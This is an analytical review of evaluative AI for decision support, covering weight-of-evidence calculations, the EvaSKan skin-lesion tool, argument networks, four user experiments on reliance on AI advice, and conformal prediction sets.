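Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when a person is accountable for the result and has time to explore. For decisions at scale, he accepts that recommendations may be best. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) names medicine, law and critical infrastructure as suitable fields and acknowledges that the approach takes more mental effort. But whole fields are too broad a category, because they can include consequential decisions that are made frequently. A radiologist who reads mammograms all day, for example, sees too many images to explore several hypotheses for each.

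People who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, which Miller himself calls a very real risk. His framework assumes, as earlier work did, that people care about a machine's output. He replies that people will have more control and will be following a process that comes naturally to them. It is not yet clear whether this is enough, because the first experimental results conflict. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people decided more accurately with an evaluative AI tool, while *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement.

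For people who do pay attention, the problem is that the evidence may be wrong. An evaluative tool built on Jabbour and colleagues' biased model would list body fat as evidence for heart failure, and a doctor already considering that diagnosis might find this reassuring. Because the tool makes no recommendation, its influence depends on how it calculates the evidence.

### Weight of evidence

Miller's prototype does not specify how the tool decides which findings go in which column. One method he mentions is weight of evidence, which also goes back to Peirce, who wrote about it in 1878. The statistician I. J. Good popularised it from 1950, and Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted it for explaining machine-learning models. For a hypothesis *h* and a finding *x*,

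woe(*h* | *x*) = log[P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)]

The top of the fraction is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is its probability if the hypothesis is false. If fever is twice as common among patients with flu as among those without it, fever has a weight of log 2, or about 0.69, in favour of flu (all logarithms here are natural). A finding that is less common with flu than without it has a negative weight and counts against flu, and one that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero.

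The logarithm makes the weights easy to use with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and

log odds after the finding = log odds before the finding + weight of evidence

The first term on the right depends on how common the disease is, and the second on what the doctor has found. Many explanation methods, including LIME, explain the model's final probability, which combines the two. Separating them may help people who tend to forget how common a disease is, but only if they then combine the two. A doctor who looks only at the weights could see strong evidence for a very rare disease and conclude that the patient probably has it. When Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested the method with ten machine-learning practitioners, seven struggled with the starting probabilities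 in the tutorial.

Their tutorial described weights below 1.15 as "not worth mentioning", those from 1.15 to 2.3 as substantial, those from 2.3 to 4.61 as strong, and anything higher as decisive. At these limits, the findings are about 3, 10 and 100 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues wanted to explain why a model had made a prediction. If the model was too complex to supply the necessary probabilities, they proposed estimating them from its predictions rather than from the true answers. This is right for their purpose, but it would be a mistake in a tool for doctors, because the weights would describe which findings lead the model to predict flu, whether or not the patients have it.

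Le and colleagues turned the method into evaluative AI by letting the user select any hypothesis and see the weights for and against it. They estimated the probabilities with a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier trained on cases with known answers. The classifier assumes that, within each category, each measurement follows a bell curve and is independent of the others. The tool can therefore add the weights of all the findings to get a total for each hypothesis.

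### When adding the weights misleads

An invented case shows how this works and where it goes wrong. Suppose a lesion must be one of the three diagnoses Miller's prototype highlights, all equally likely at first. The lesion bleeds and has recently changed colour. The table gives the probability of each finding under each diagnosis.

| Finding | Basal cell carcinoma | Melanoma | Actinic keratosis |
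|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Recent colour change | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

To weigh the evidence for carcinoma, the tool needs the probability of each finding in patients without carcinoma. Half of them have melanoma and half have keratosis, so the probability is the average of the two: 0.225 for bleeding and 0.50 for colour change. The weights for carcinoma are

bleeding: log(0.60 / 0.225) = +0.98

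colour change: log(0.20 / 0.50) = −0.92

They add up to +0.06, so the two findings together seem to favour carcinoma very slightly.

Now suppose that the findings are independent within each diagnosis, as the naive Bayes classifier assumes. The probability of seeing both is then 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 with carcinoma, 0.21 with melanoma and 0.045 with keratosis. The average for the last two is 0.1275, and the exact weight of both findings is

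log(0.12 / 0.1275) = −0.06

The evidence is slightly against carcinoma, and the sum had the wrong sign.

The sum is wrong because "not carcinoma" combines melanoma and keratosis. Melanoma makes both bleeding and colour change more likely than keratosis does, so the two findings tend to occur together among patients without carcinoma. If one of these patients has a lesion that bleeds, melanoma is twice as likely as keratosis. This raises the probability of a colour change without carcinoma from 0.50 to 0.57, and changes its weight from −0.92 to −1.04, which gives the right total. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues include this correction in their general formula, but use separate weights when the full calculation is impractical. The correction also makes each weight depend on the order of the findings. If the doctor considers the colour change first, bleeding has a weight of +0.86 instead of +0.98,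 which could confuse someone comparing the bars on a screen.

Researchers knew about this problem in the days of expert systems. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, proved a result for three or more hypotheses of which exactly one is true. If the findings are independent both when each hypothesis is true and when it is false, at most one finding can change the probability of any given hypothesis. Both findings in the example change the probability of carcinoma, so they cannot be independent in both cases. MYCIN's method of combining certainty factors had the same weakness. Heckerman, in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that giving certainty factors a consistent probabilistic meaning requires the same two kinds of independence.

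The error in the example is small. Carcinoma starts at 33%, and its true probability after both findings is 32%, while the summed weights imply 35%. But adding the weights can also put the wrong diagnosis first. Suppose that only 5% of keratoses bleed and 45% of melanomas have changed colour, with the other figures as before. The summed weights are then +0.60 for carcinoma and +0.51 for melanoma, although the true probabilities are 44% and 50%. Le and colleagues suggest that when all hypotheses are equally likely at the start, a tool can pick the one with the highest total, but this shortcut can fail when there are three hypotheses rather than two.

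Even the exact weight of −0.06 could mislead a doctor, because it suggests that the findings have almost no bearing on carcinoma. Comparing carcinoma with one other diagnosis at a time shows their relevance more clearly.

| Comparison | Bleeding | Colour change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma against melanoma | +0.69 | −1.25 | −0.56 |
| Carcinoma against keratosis | +1.39 | −0.41 | +0.98 |

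The findings favour melanoma over carcinoma, and carcinoma over keratosis. When carcinoma is compared with everything else, these two effects nearly cancel out. The totals in this table are also exact, because neither side of a comparison is a mixture. The drawback is the number of comparisons, because the seven diagnoses in Miller's prototype form 21 pairs.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also think that comparing one class with all the others is unhelpful when there are many classes. They break the explanation into steps, such as first showing why a disease is viral rather than bacterial, then why it is flu rather than another viral disease. This needs fewer comparisons, though most steps still involve groups of different classes.

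The verbal scale can also understate evidence. Bleeding and colour change both have weights below 1.15, so on this scale they are not worth mentioning. Yet bleeding alone raises the probability of carcinoma from 33% to 57%.

All of this assumes that the findings are independent within each diagnosis. If carcinomas that bleed are also more likely to scar, a tool that adds a weight for each finding will count some evidence twice.

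Le and colleagues also propose multiplying each weight by a number for how important the user considers the finding. In their example, a clinician sees that dense hair over a lesion has a high weight, knows it is irrelevant and sets its importance to zero. This is a sensible way to use information the model lacks. Other values are harder to justify. Doubling a weight counts the finding twice, so the clinician can no longer use the total to work out how far to shift the odds. A clinician who favours one diagnosis could also raise the importance of the findings that support it.

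### Finding evidence in an image

An image doesn't come with a list of findings, so *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) first reduces it to a few concepts, which are visual features that a person might recognise, and then calculates a weight for each. Weighting every pixel instead would produce too many numbers for anyone to make sense of, and the probabilities would be very difficult to estimate. The team's web application for skin lesions, EvaSKan, lets the user upload a close-up photograph, pick one of seven diagnoses and see which features count for and against it.

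The tool can find concepts in two ways. One starts with 12 features that dermatologists have names for, such as irregular streaks or a blue-whitish veil. The main collection of 10,015 skin images had no labels for these features, so the researchers took labelled images from another collection. For each feature, they trained a detector on 50 images that had it and 50 that didn't.

The other way needs no labels. It looks for patterns that recur inside an image-recognition network and reduces them to a small number, eight in the demonstration. These have no names, so the doctor sees "Feature 3" with an outline on the patient's image and on five training images that share it. This saves experts from labelling and could draw attention to signs that nobody has named. But, much as with heat maps, the doctor has to interpret the outlined regions, working out what they have in common before judging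 whether it matters.

The researchers replaced the network's last layer, which chooses the diagnosis, with the weight-of-evidence calculation. They tested how well the modified network classified 140 images, 20 for each diagnosis. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of lesions of a given type that a model identifies with the share of its labels for that type that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

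| Network | Original | Eight unnamed features | Twelve named features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 73.1 |
| ResNeXt50 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet152 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 74.1 |

Switching to a handful of concepts reduced accuracy only slightly. Scores typically varied by five to eight points between runs, more than any of the differences between the original networks and the versions with weights. With ResNeXt50, seven unnamed features were enough to match the original, which used 2,048.

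Le and colleagues take this as a sign that the evidence is accurate, but the test measured only which diagnosis ranked first, which an evaluative tool need not display. A model can rank the right diagnosis first even when its evidence is misleading. In the first version of the invented case, the summed weights put melanoma, carcinoma and keratosis in the correct order, but the sum for carcinoma had the wrong sign. To test the evidence itself, researchers could check whether the features are present in the images and whether the weights match how often those features occur with each disease. The team had not yet asked dermatologists to assess the tool.

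EvaSKan also uses less information than Miller's prototype, which listed itching and bleeding alongside features of the lesion. A weight-of-evidence tool could include what the patient reports if someone had recorded it for enough past patients to estimate the probabilities.

### Arguments in place of weights

Separate weights also cannot represent a chain of reasoning, such as one from a test result to a diagnosis to a treatment. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of arguments instead. In its example, symptoms such as fever and cough support or attack diagnoses such as viral pneumonia, and the diagnoses support or attack treatments. One piece of evidence can also attack another, so a doctor could add that a test result is unreliable.

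Every argument and link starts with a number between 0 and 1. A program calculates the strength of each argument from its starting number and the strengths of whatever supports or attacks it. In the illustration, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, and a drug to open the airways gets 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change a number or add an argument and see how the ranking changes. Yin and colleagues also list properties that a sensible ranking should have. One is that more evidence for a hypothesis never lowers its rank, and they note that several existing calculation methods have this property.

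The numbers are harder to interpret than weights of evidence. A strength of 0.40 does not mean the treatment has a 40% chance of working, and the starting number for a symptom may represent its severity or someone's confidence in it. Researchers can check a weight of evidence against patient records by counting how often a finding occurs with each disease, but it is less clear what they would check a strength against.

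A ranked list also makes the tool more like Bluster. In 2023 Miller counted ranked lists as a form of recommendation. Yin and colleagues, including Miller, treat the ranking as the system's preferences given the evidence and leave the decision to the person. But the person may still fixate on the top-ranked treatment.

So far the proposal is a research agenda with no user tests. It assumes that the network has already been built correctly, and Yin and colleagues describe extracting arguments reliably as a core bottleneck. They suggest that language models may help, and that doctors could challenge any evidence the models made up. A system open to such challenges also lets users add misleading evidence, by accident or on purpose, so the researchers suggest restricting who may contribute and giving less weight to less trusted sources.

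## Experiments that test evaluative AI

Researchers have run four experiments on tools simpler than Yin and colleagues' networks of arguments, with tasks involving house prices, incomes, word puzzles and suspicious ships. People made better decisions with an evaluative tool in only two of the four. In both of those, the AI was wrong half the time, which favours any design that makes people follow the AI less. Tim Miller, who proposed evaluative AI, is an author of three of the four papers, including both with positive results.

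### House prices with evidence for every option

In 2024 Le, Miller and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, were low, medium or high. Everyone saw the same six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence without the answer, and had to guess which price range it concerned. The evaluative group saw no answer either, but could look at the weight of evidence for and against each of the three ranges.

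| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence without the answer | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Agreement with right answers minus agreement with wrong ones | 8 points | 5 points | 22 points |
| Average time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

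The evaluative group had a significantly better Brier score than the group given recommendations (p = 0.016). The difference was about a third of the typical spread between participants. The evaluative group did not take longer, although Miller had expected this kind of tool to demand more work. But no group did well. The score appears to compare people's confidence in their chosen answer with whether it was right. If so, someone who claimed to be 50% sure of every answer would have scored 0.25, which is better than each of the three groups' averages.

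The fourth row of the table, calculated from the two above it, is more encouraging. Agreement with the AI fell by 21 points when its answer was wrong and by 7 points when it was right. If the evidence had only made people less inclined to agree with the AI, the two falls would have been similar.

However, the experiment had no group that worked without AI. People without help will also tend to agree with a model more often when it is right, because some houses are easy for both. So the evidence may have improved people's judgement, or the recommendation may have stopped them from using judgement they already had. Doing better than the group that saw evidence without the answer shows little, because those people didn't know what the evidence was for.

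The recommendation group also could not tell how certain the model was. The researchers had picked the houses so that the model was very uncertain about half of them. Someone who sees the evidence for every option can notice this uncertainty, because two price ranges will have about equally strong support. A confidence score like the one in Bansal and colleagues' experiments would have shown it in a single number.

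### What happens with a better AI

Le and colleagues chose six houses that the model got right and six that it got wrong. This gave over-reliance as much weight in the results as under-reliance, but few organisations would use a tool that is wrong half the time.

The published rates give a rough idea of how the evaluative design would compare with a more accurate AI. Let *p* be the share of houses that the AI gets right. Evidence for every option reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points and agreement with right answers by 6.6. Assume, generously, that everyone who avoided a wrong answer picked the right one. The two designs then lead to equal accuracy when

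0.206(1 − *p*) = 0.066*p*, or *p* ≈ 0.76

If the AI were right more than about 76% of the time, people would do better with the recommendation than with the evaluative design. At 90%, they would be about four points less accurate with the evaluative design. The real threshold is probably lower, because someone who rejects a wrong price range still has to choose between two others. If only half of the avoided mistakes became right answers, the evaluative design would lose its advantage at about 61%.

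These figures are only a guide, for the same reasons as the similar estimate for cognitive forcing.

### When the evidence is misleading

Le and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out how people used the evidence. They asked 95 new participants about the same houses and had them explain each answer. They did this in a separate experiment because having to give reasons can itself make people think harder.

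Participants in the evaluative group mentioned the evidence more often than any other group on ten of the 12 houses. Some used it to recognise close cases. One participant noticed that low and medium had similar amounts of support, then chose medium because the house's age counted heavily against low. People in the recommendation group sometimes caught mistakes too, using their own knowledge of houses. One rejected the model's answer because the house was very old, "which is overlooked by the model".

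For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone in the evaluative group chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence and leave it for future work.

Looking at more options could not have helped these participants, because the evidence for every option came from the same mistaken model, and the three displays agreed with each other. Evidence this lopsided also shows which answer the model rates highest, so withholding the recommendation makes little difference. An evaluative tool can warn users when a model rates two options about equally, but not when the model is confidently wrong, as it was for three of the 12 houses.

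People can still reject misleading evidence if they have information the model lacks, as the participant with the very old house did. Otherwise they need a source outside the model, such as a surveyor's report or the prices of neighbouring houses.

### Estimating people's incomes

Jaroslaw Kornowicz of Paderborn University, who had no part in Miller's proposal, tested one element of it in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. In his experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that a person earned more than the median income. Each participant judged four real people using 20 characteristics, including age, education, height and whether the person smoked. The study appeared as a preprint in November 2024 and in the *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction* in 2025.

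The AI was a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the characteristics into a probability. It classified 15 of the 20 people in the pool correctly. GPT-4o turned scores from SHAP, the feature attribution method, into short written arguments. The evaluative group had one button to see the arguments that a person had a high income and another to see the arguments against.

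| What people had | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| All the evidence, no recommendation | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and all the evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI (evidence behind buttons) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, not far from the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score. The model's own estimates scored 0.178. Kornowicz found no significant difference between the five groups (p = 0.154) and concluded that the framework had not improved decisions.

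The averages are less favourable to the evaluative tool than "no difference" suggests. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from 0.008 better than no AI to 0.068 worse, so any benefit is likely to be small. Compared with the recommendation alone, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.09 worse, but this probably exaggerates the gap because it is the largest of ten possible comparisons. Scores also varied most in the evaluative group, and Kornowicz's test used ranks, which limit the influence of extreme scores. A minority of people who were confidently wrong may therefore account for much of the poor average.

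Only 63% of the evaluative group opened both sets of arguments for all four people. Those who opened both usually did so within seconds, so they saw the same screen as the group that was shown all the evidence from the start. They had few other ways to use the tool because the task had only two possible answers. An argument for a high income was also an argument against a low one, and there were no other hypotheses to explore.

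The arguments also took effort to use. One example gave nine reasons against a person having a high income and eight in favour, each described as strong, medium or small, and the reader had to turn them into a probability. Being divorced was among the reasons against, and being married was among the reasons in favour. The person may have remarried, or GPT-4o may have misread the data, but the reader could not tell which.

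After the task, participants described how they had decided. In the group without AI, 92% mentioned at least one characteristic of the people they had judged, compared with 55% in the evaluative group. Kornowicz interprets this as people handing some of their thinking over to the AI. That may be right, but participants who had help from an AI could also write about the AI itself, and about half of the evaluative group mentioned it.

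### How much evidence people require

Two people can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such differences in an experiment with 290 people from the UK. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether several of them shared a given theme. The puzzles included words that only seemed to fit. GPT-4 produced the AI's answers in advance, and the researchers arranged for 70% of them to be right.

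Benk and Miller analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how readily they say yes. It starts from two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of real themes that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of false themes that they accept. Then

sensitivity = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

criterion = −½[Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

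Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

Suppose one person accepts 84% of real themes and 16% of false ones. Their sensitivity is 1 − (−1) = 2 and their criterion is 0, so they do not lean towards either answer. A more cautious person accepts 50% of real themes and only 2.3% of false ones. Their sensitivity is also about 0 − (−2) = 2, but their criterion is 1. This second person distinguishes real themes from false ones equally well but needs more evidence before accepting a theme.

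The experiment found no significant differences between the groups in Brier score or overall sensitivity, but the groups did differ in criterion. The table gives the change in criterion compared with people who had no AI. A negative number means that people accepted a theme on less evidence.

| Design | Change in criterion | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| Recommendation with explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 | < 0.001 |
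| Recommendation, with alternatives to explore | −0.21 | < 0.001 |
| Evidence and uncertainty, no recommendation | −0.09 | 0.137 |

Explanations influenced people more than a recommendation alone did, as one would expect if explanations are persuasive. Letting people explore alternatives did not undo the effect of a recommendation, which supports Miller's view that the recommendation should be removed.

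The evidence for the evaluative design is weaker than the p-values make it seem. The design did not differ significantly from no AI, but this does not show that it differed significantly from the recommendation alone. The gap between the evaluative design and the recommendation alone is 0.10, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.1. Only the gap between the evaluative design and the recommendation with an explanation is clearly too large to be due to chance.

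### Is a lower threshold harmful?

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. They give the example of a forensic analyst who starts to accept weaker evidence that a suspect matches, and so makes more false accusations. But in the experiment, people without AI were already very cautious, with an estimated criterion of 1.16. If real and false themes are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the ideal criterion is 0, so recommendations moved people in the right direction.

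For example, someone with a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 1.16 accepts about 25% of real themes and 5% of false ones. If the criterion falls by 0.34, to 0.82, they accept 37% of real themes and 9% of false ones. With equal numbers of real and false themes, their accuracy rises from 60% to 64%. The lower criterion is better here unless a false alarm is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a miss. A wrong answer in a word puzzle is not that harmful, but a false accusation could easily be that much worse than a missed suspect.

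Participants who accepted a theme also had to pick out the words that belonged to it. This extra work gave them a small reason to reject themes and may explain some of their caution.

The result also depends on how often the AI accepts themes. If unaided people seldom accept a theme and the AI does so more often, anyone who follows the AI will end up with a lower criterion. An AI that seldom accepted themes could raise the criterion. The experiment therefore shows that recommendations can change how much evidence people require, but it only weakly supports the idea that recommendations generally make people less careful.

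People who saw recommendations, with or without explanations, also lowered their thresholds between the ten practice puzzles and the ten test puzzles. Benk and Miller suggest that the advice acted as a moving anchor. But participants got feedback during practice, so those who kept missing real themes had good reason to become less strict. The evaluative group did not lower its threshold. Its sensitivity improved more than any other group's, but it took longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for the plain recommendation group.

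The paper also concludes that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices, because participants who knew more about the task were better at telling themes apart but used similar criteria to those who knew less. All the participants were laypeople, so "experts" here means those who knew more about the task. To find out whether knowledge protects people, researchers would have to check whether the shift is smaller among those who know more.

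### Working out where a ship is going

Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025) report the other positive result in *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, which Miller co-wrote. In their experiment, 275 people watched a ship's route on a map and estimated how likely each possible destination was. They then decided whether to send the coast guard, since some ships might have been entering prohibited waters, avoiding surveillance or switching off their signals.

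The AI calculated the best route to each destination and compared it with the ship's actual movements. If the ship's path would have been a detour on the way to a port, the ship was probably not heading there. For each destination, the evaluative tool then showed the movement that most supported it and the movement that counted most against it.

Alshehri and colleagues compared this evaluative tool with two versions of an earlier method, which explained why the predicted destination was likely and why the others were not. In complex scenarios, people using the evaluative tool decided more accurately and faster, and relied on the AI more appropriately. The AI was right in half of the scenarios. Each participant saw only six scenarios, four of them complex, and no group worked without AI.

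The paper's example of a car in a town shows that the most important evidence can be hard to pick out. The car might be going to a park, a petrol station or a supermarket. The tool calculates a weight for the supermarket after each of six movements: 0, 0, 0.22, 0.26, 0.51 and 0.64. It selects the sixth movement as the best evidence because it has the highest weight. But each weight includes the effect of all the earlier movements. The sixth movement added only 0.13, while the fifth, when the car passed the turning for the petrol station, added 0.25.

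Alshehri and colleagues saw this problem with the evidence against a destination, where the latest movement would often have had the lowest weight. For that evidence, they instead select the movement that caused the biggest fall. They did not make the same change for evidence in favour, so the tool can point people to the most recent movement when an earlier one was more informative.

### Why the results differ

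| Experiment | Possible answers | AI accuracy | Decisions with evaluative AI | Miller an author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, house prices | 3 | 50% | Better than with a recommendation | Yes |
| Alshehri and colleagues, ships | Several | 50% | Better than with earlier explanations, in complex scenarios | Yes |
| Benk and Miller, word puzzles | 2 | 70% | No significant difference | Yes |
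| Kornowicz, incomes | 2 | 75% | No significant difference | No |

Evaluative AI did better in the two experiments where the AI was right half the time, but not in the two where it was right 70% or 75% of the time. This fits the rough threshold of 61% to 76% calculated from the house-price results. However, the four experiments also differ in other ways, so they cannot establish that accuracy is the reason. A better test would vary the AI's accuracy within one task and include people with no AI and people who see a recommendation with a confidence score.

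Miller's involvement matches the results less closely, because his study with Benk also found no gain in accuracy. Still, only his group has found that people decide better with evaluative AI, and independent researchers have not repeated either positive experiment.

The number of possible answers may also matter, because comparing evidence across options is more useful when there are at least three. Kornowicz recommends testing tasks with more than two. He also considers his income task more objective and realistic than sorting houses into price ranges, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that their task was somewhat subjective.

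The displays differed in ways that could favour either side. Le and colleagues showed some evidence by default. Kornowicz worried that this might act as an anchor, so he hid the evidence behind buttons. Hiding it is closer to Miller's idea that people should choose what to explore, but more than a third of participants skipped at least some of the evidence. The buttons can't fully explain why participants did not do significantly better than people without AI, because those who saw all the evidence at once didn't either. In Kornowicz's pretest, people had also struggled with bar charts like the ones Le and colleagues used, so he added written arguments.

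Payment is a less likely explanation. Le and colleagues paid a £2 bonus to participants who got at least nine of the 12 houses right. The AI was right about only six, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it. Kornowicz offered up to £6 for four estimates, depending on their Brier score. His participants had more to gain from each judgement and a direct reason to state their confidence honestly, yet they benefited less from the evidence. However, his bonus was zero for any score of 0.25 or worse, so people who expected to do badly had nothing to lose by making extreme guesses. This may have added to the spread in scores.

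None of these experiments tests the whole proposal. The prototype in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* first shortens the list of options, but this step does little when there are only two or three. Participants in at least three of the four experiments were laypeople working online rather than the accountable decision-makers Miller had in mind.

### Trying evaluative tools with clinicians

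An extended version of the house-price paper, from 2025, adds a study of skin-cancer diagnosis with EvaSKan, the tool that Le and colleagues built to find evidence in images. Participants used one version that recommended a diagnosis and another that gave evidence for whichever diagnosis they selected. They assigned a likelihood to each of seven diagnoses and rated which version was better. Interviewers then asked them questions such as whether they had looked at the evidence and whether they had found other evidence in the original image. Researchers can learn from such interviews why an expert distrusts a piece of evidence, but not which version leads to fewer missed cancers.

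The evidence had obvious weaknesses. The tool displayed seven features, two of them named "irregular pigmentation" and a third "dark irregular pigmentation", so it may have counted much the same evidence three times. Another feature was lines formed by hair, which are irrelevant to the diagnosis. The tutorial did warn participants that the tool could find the wrong evidence or weigh it wrongly.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, by Tor Sporsem and colleagues in Norway, reports an 18-month study of a team building a hospital tool to predict the risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from three-minute videos of infants. The team tried standard methods of explaining the model, but none satisfied the clinicians. It had more success with a simple graph of the model's predictions. Three clinicians tested the software on nine infants and came to trust it once they could examine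 a prediction in detail and compare it with their own assessment.

The researchers used Miller's framework to interpret what they saw, but did not compare an evaluative tool with an alternative. The software also gave a risk score instead of evidence for and against a diagnosis. It was more like the critiquing programs of the 1980s than like Prudence, because clinicians made their own assessment first.

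To protect the infants, the hospital allowed the team to reveal each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, so the predictions could not influence those decisions. The sample was also too small to show whether the clinicians trusted the right predictions. About one in ten infants in the screening programme has cerebral palsy, so a group of nine has roughly a 39% chance of including no cases. Clinicians can also usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is between one and two years old.

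## Option sets, continuous aid for pilots, and AI that asks questions

Evaluative AI gives people evidence about several options so that they don't fixate on one. A tool can also shorten the list of options, help people follow a situation before they have to decide anything, or ask them questions. All of these have had some success in experiments. However, short lists have worked best when people had to choose from them, which fits poorly with the idea that people decide better when they have more control.

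### How to build a prediction set

A prediction set is a short list of options built to contain the correct one a chosen percentage of the time. Conformal prediction makes such lists from the output of almost any classifier, even one whose probabilities are unreliable. It measures how the classifier did on past cases with known answers and uses the results to set how long the lists should be.

Here is an invented example. A hospital has a classifier that gives probabilities for four illnesses, and it wants lists that include the right illness for 90% of patients. It takes 19 past patients who were not in the classifier's training data and gives each one a score:

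score = 1 − probability the classifier gave to the patient's true illness

A low score means that the classifier gave the right illness a high probability. The hospital sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 18th, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.75, the tool then lists, for each new patient, every illness that would score 0.75 or less, which means every illness with a probability of at least 0.25.

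If the classifier gives a patient 0.48 for flu, 0.31 for a cold, 0.15 for strep throat and 0.06 for pneumonia, the list is flu and cold. If it gives a patient 0.80 for flu, the list is flu alone. A longer list therefore shows the doctor that the classifier is less certain.

The method works because the score of a new patient from the same population is equally likely to fall into any of 20 positions among the 19 old scores. In 18 of those positions, it is no higher than the 18th smallest old score, so the true illness is on the list.

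### What the guarantee leaves out

The share of lists that contain the right answer is called coverage. The hospital's 90% is an average over patients, so it does not mean that this patient has a 90% chance of having flu or a cold. Coverage can also differ between groups. If four fifths of patients are adults and the rest are children, coverage of 95% for adults and only 70% for children still averages 90%.

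Nineteen patients is also a very small sample. The 90% coverage is an average over all the groups of 19 the hospital might have drawn, and about 8% of those groups would give a threshold with true coverage below 80%. Several hundred past patients would make such a shortfall very unlikely. But even a large sample doesn't protect the hospital if a new virus arrives and future patients stop resembling past ones.

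*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that equalising coverage across groups can make the benefits of prediction sets less equal. In one task, prediction sets improved people's accuracy less for older people, a group for which the model was less accurate, and equalising coverage widened the gap. To reach the same coverage for a group on which it is less accurate, a model has to give longer lists, which help the person choosing less.

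Even with the guarantee, the best way for a doctor to use the list is not fully defined, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. A doctor with reliable probabilities can work out which decision has the best expected result, but one who sees only "flu, cold" does not learn that the classifier gave flu about one and a half times the probability of a cold.

### Lists that people may ignore

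Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered experiment with 450 people and three tasks. Participants named everyday objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or said what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often. They could choose an answer not on the list.

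| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Model's top answer right | 83% | 67% | 91% |
| Right answer in the conformal set | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Average length of the set | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Conformal sets better than lists of three | p = 0.01 | p = 0.02 | p < 0.001 |
| More accurate | People with sets | Model alone | Model alone |

People given conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people given lists of three or no help. They were clearly faster only on the task with names.

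On the emotions task, the set included the right answer 92% of the time, but people chose it only 59% of the time. Most of their mistakes therefore came from picking the wrong emotion when the right one was in the set. The model's top answer would have been right 67% of the time.

Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer. A set with one answer is a recommendation, and people who knew how the sets worked could tell that the model was fairly sure of it. So part of the benefit may have come from showing people which recommendations the model was confident in, much as the confidence scores did in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. No group saw only the model's top answer, so we can't tell from this study whether sets are better than recommendations.

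Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues did include that comparison in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). They asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no help. Each of the other groups saw either the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set. Four of the images were ordinary. The researchers had distorted the other 12 with effects such as blur, snow and frost, which the model had not been trained to handle.

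People with conformal sets did no better on ordinary images than people with the other displays, and sometimes did worse. The sets had some advantage on distorted images, because they were more likely than the model's top ten labels to include the right one. For the hardest distorted images, the right label was in the conformal set nine times in ten, but in the top ten only two times in ten. Those sets were long, though, with 91 labels on average.

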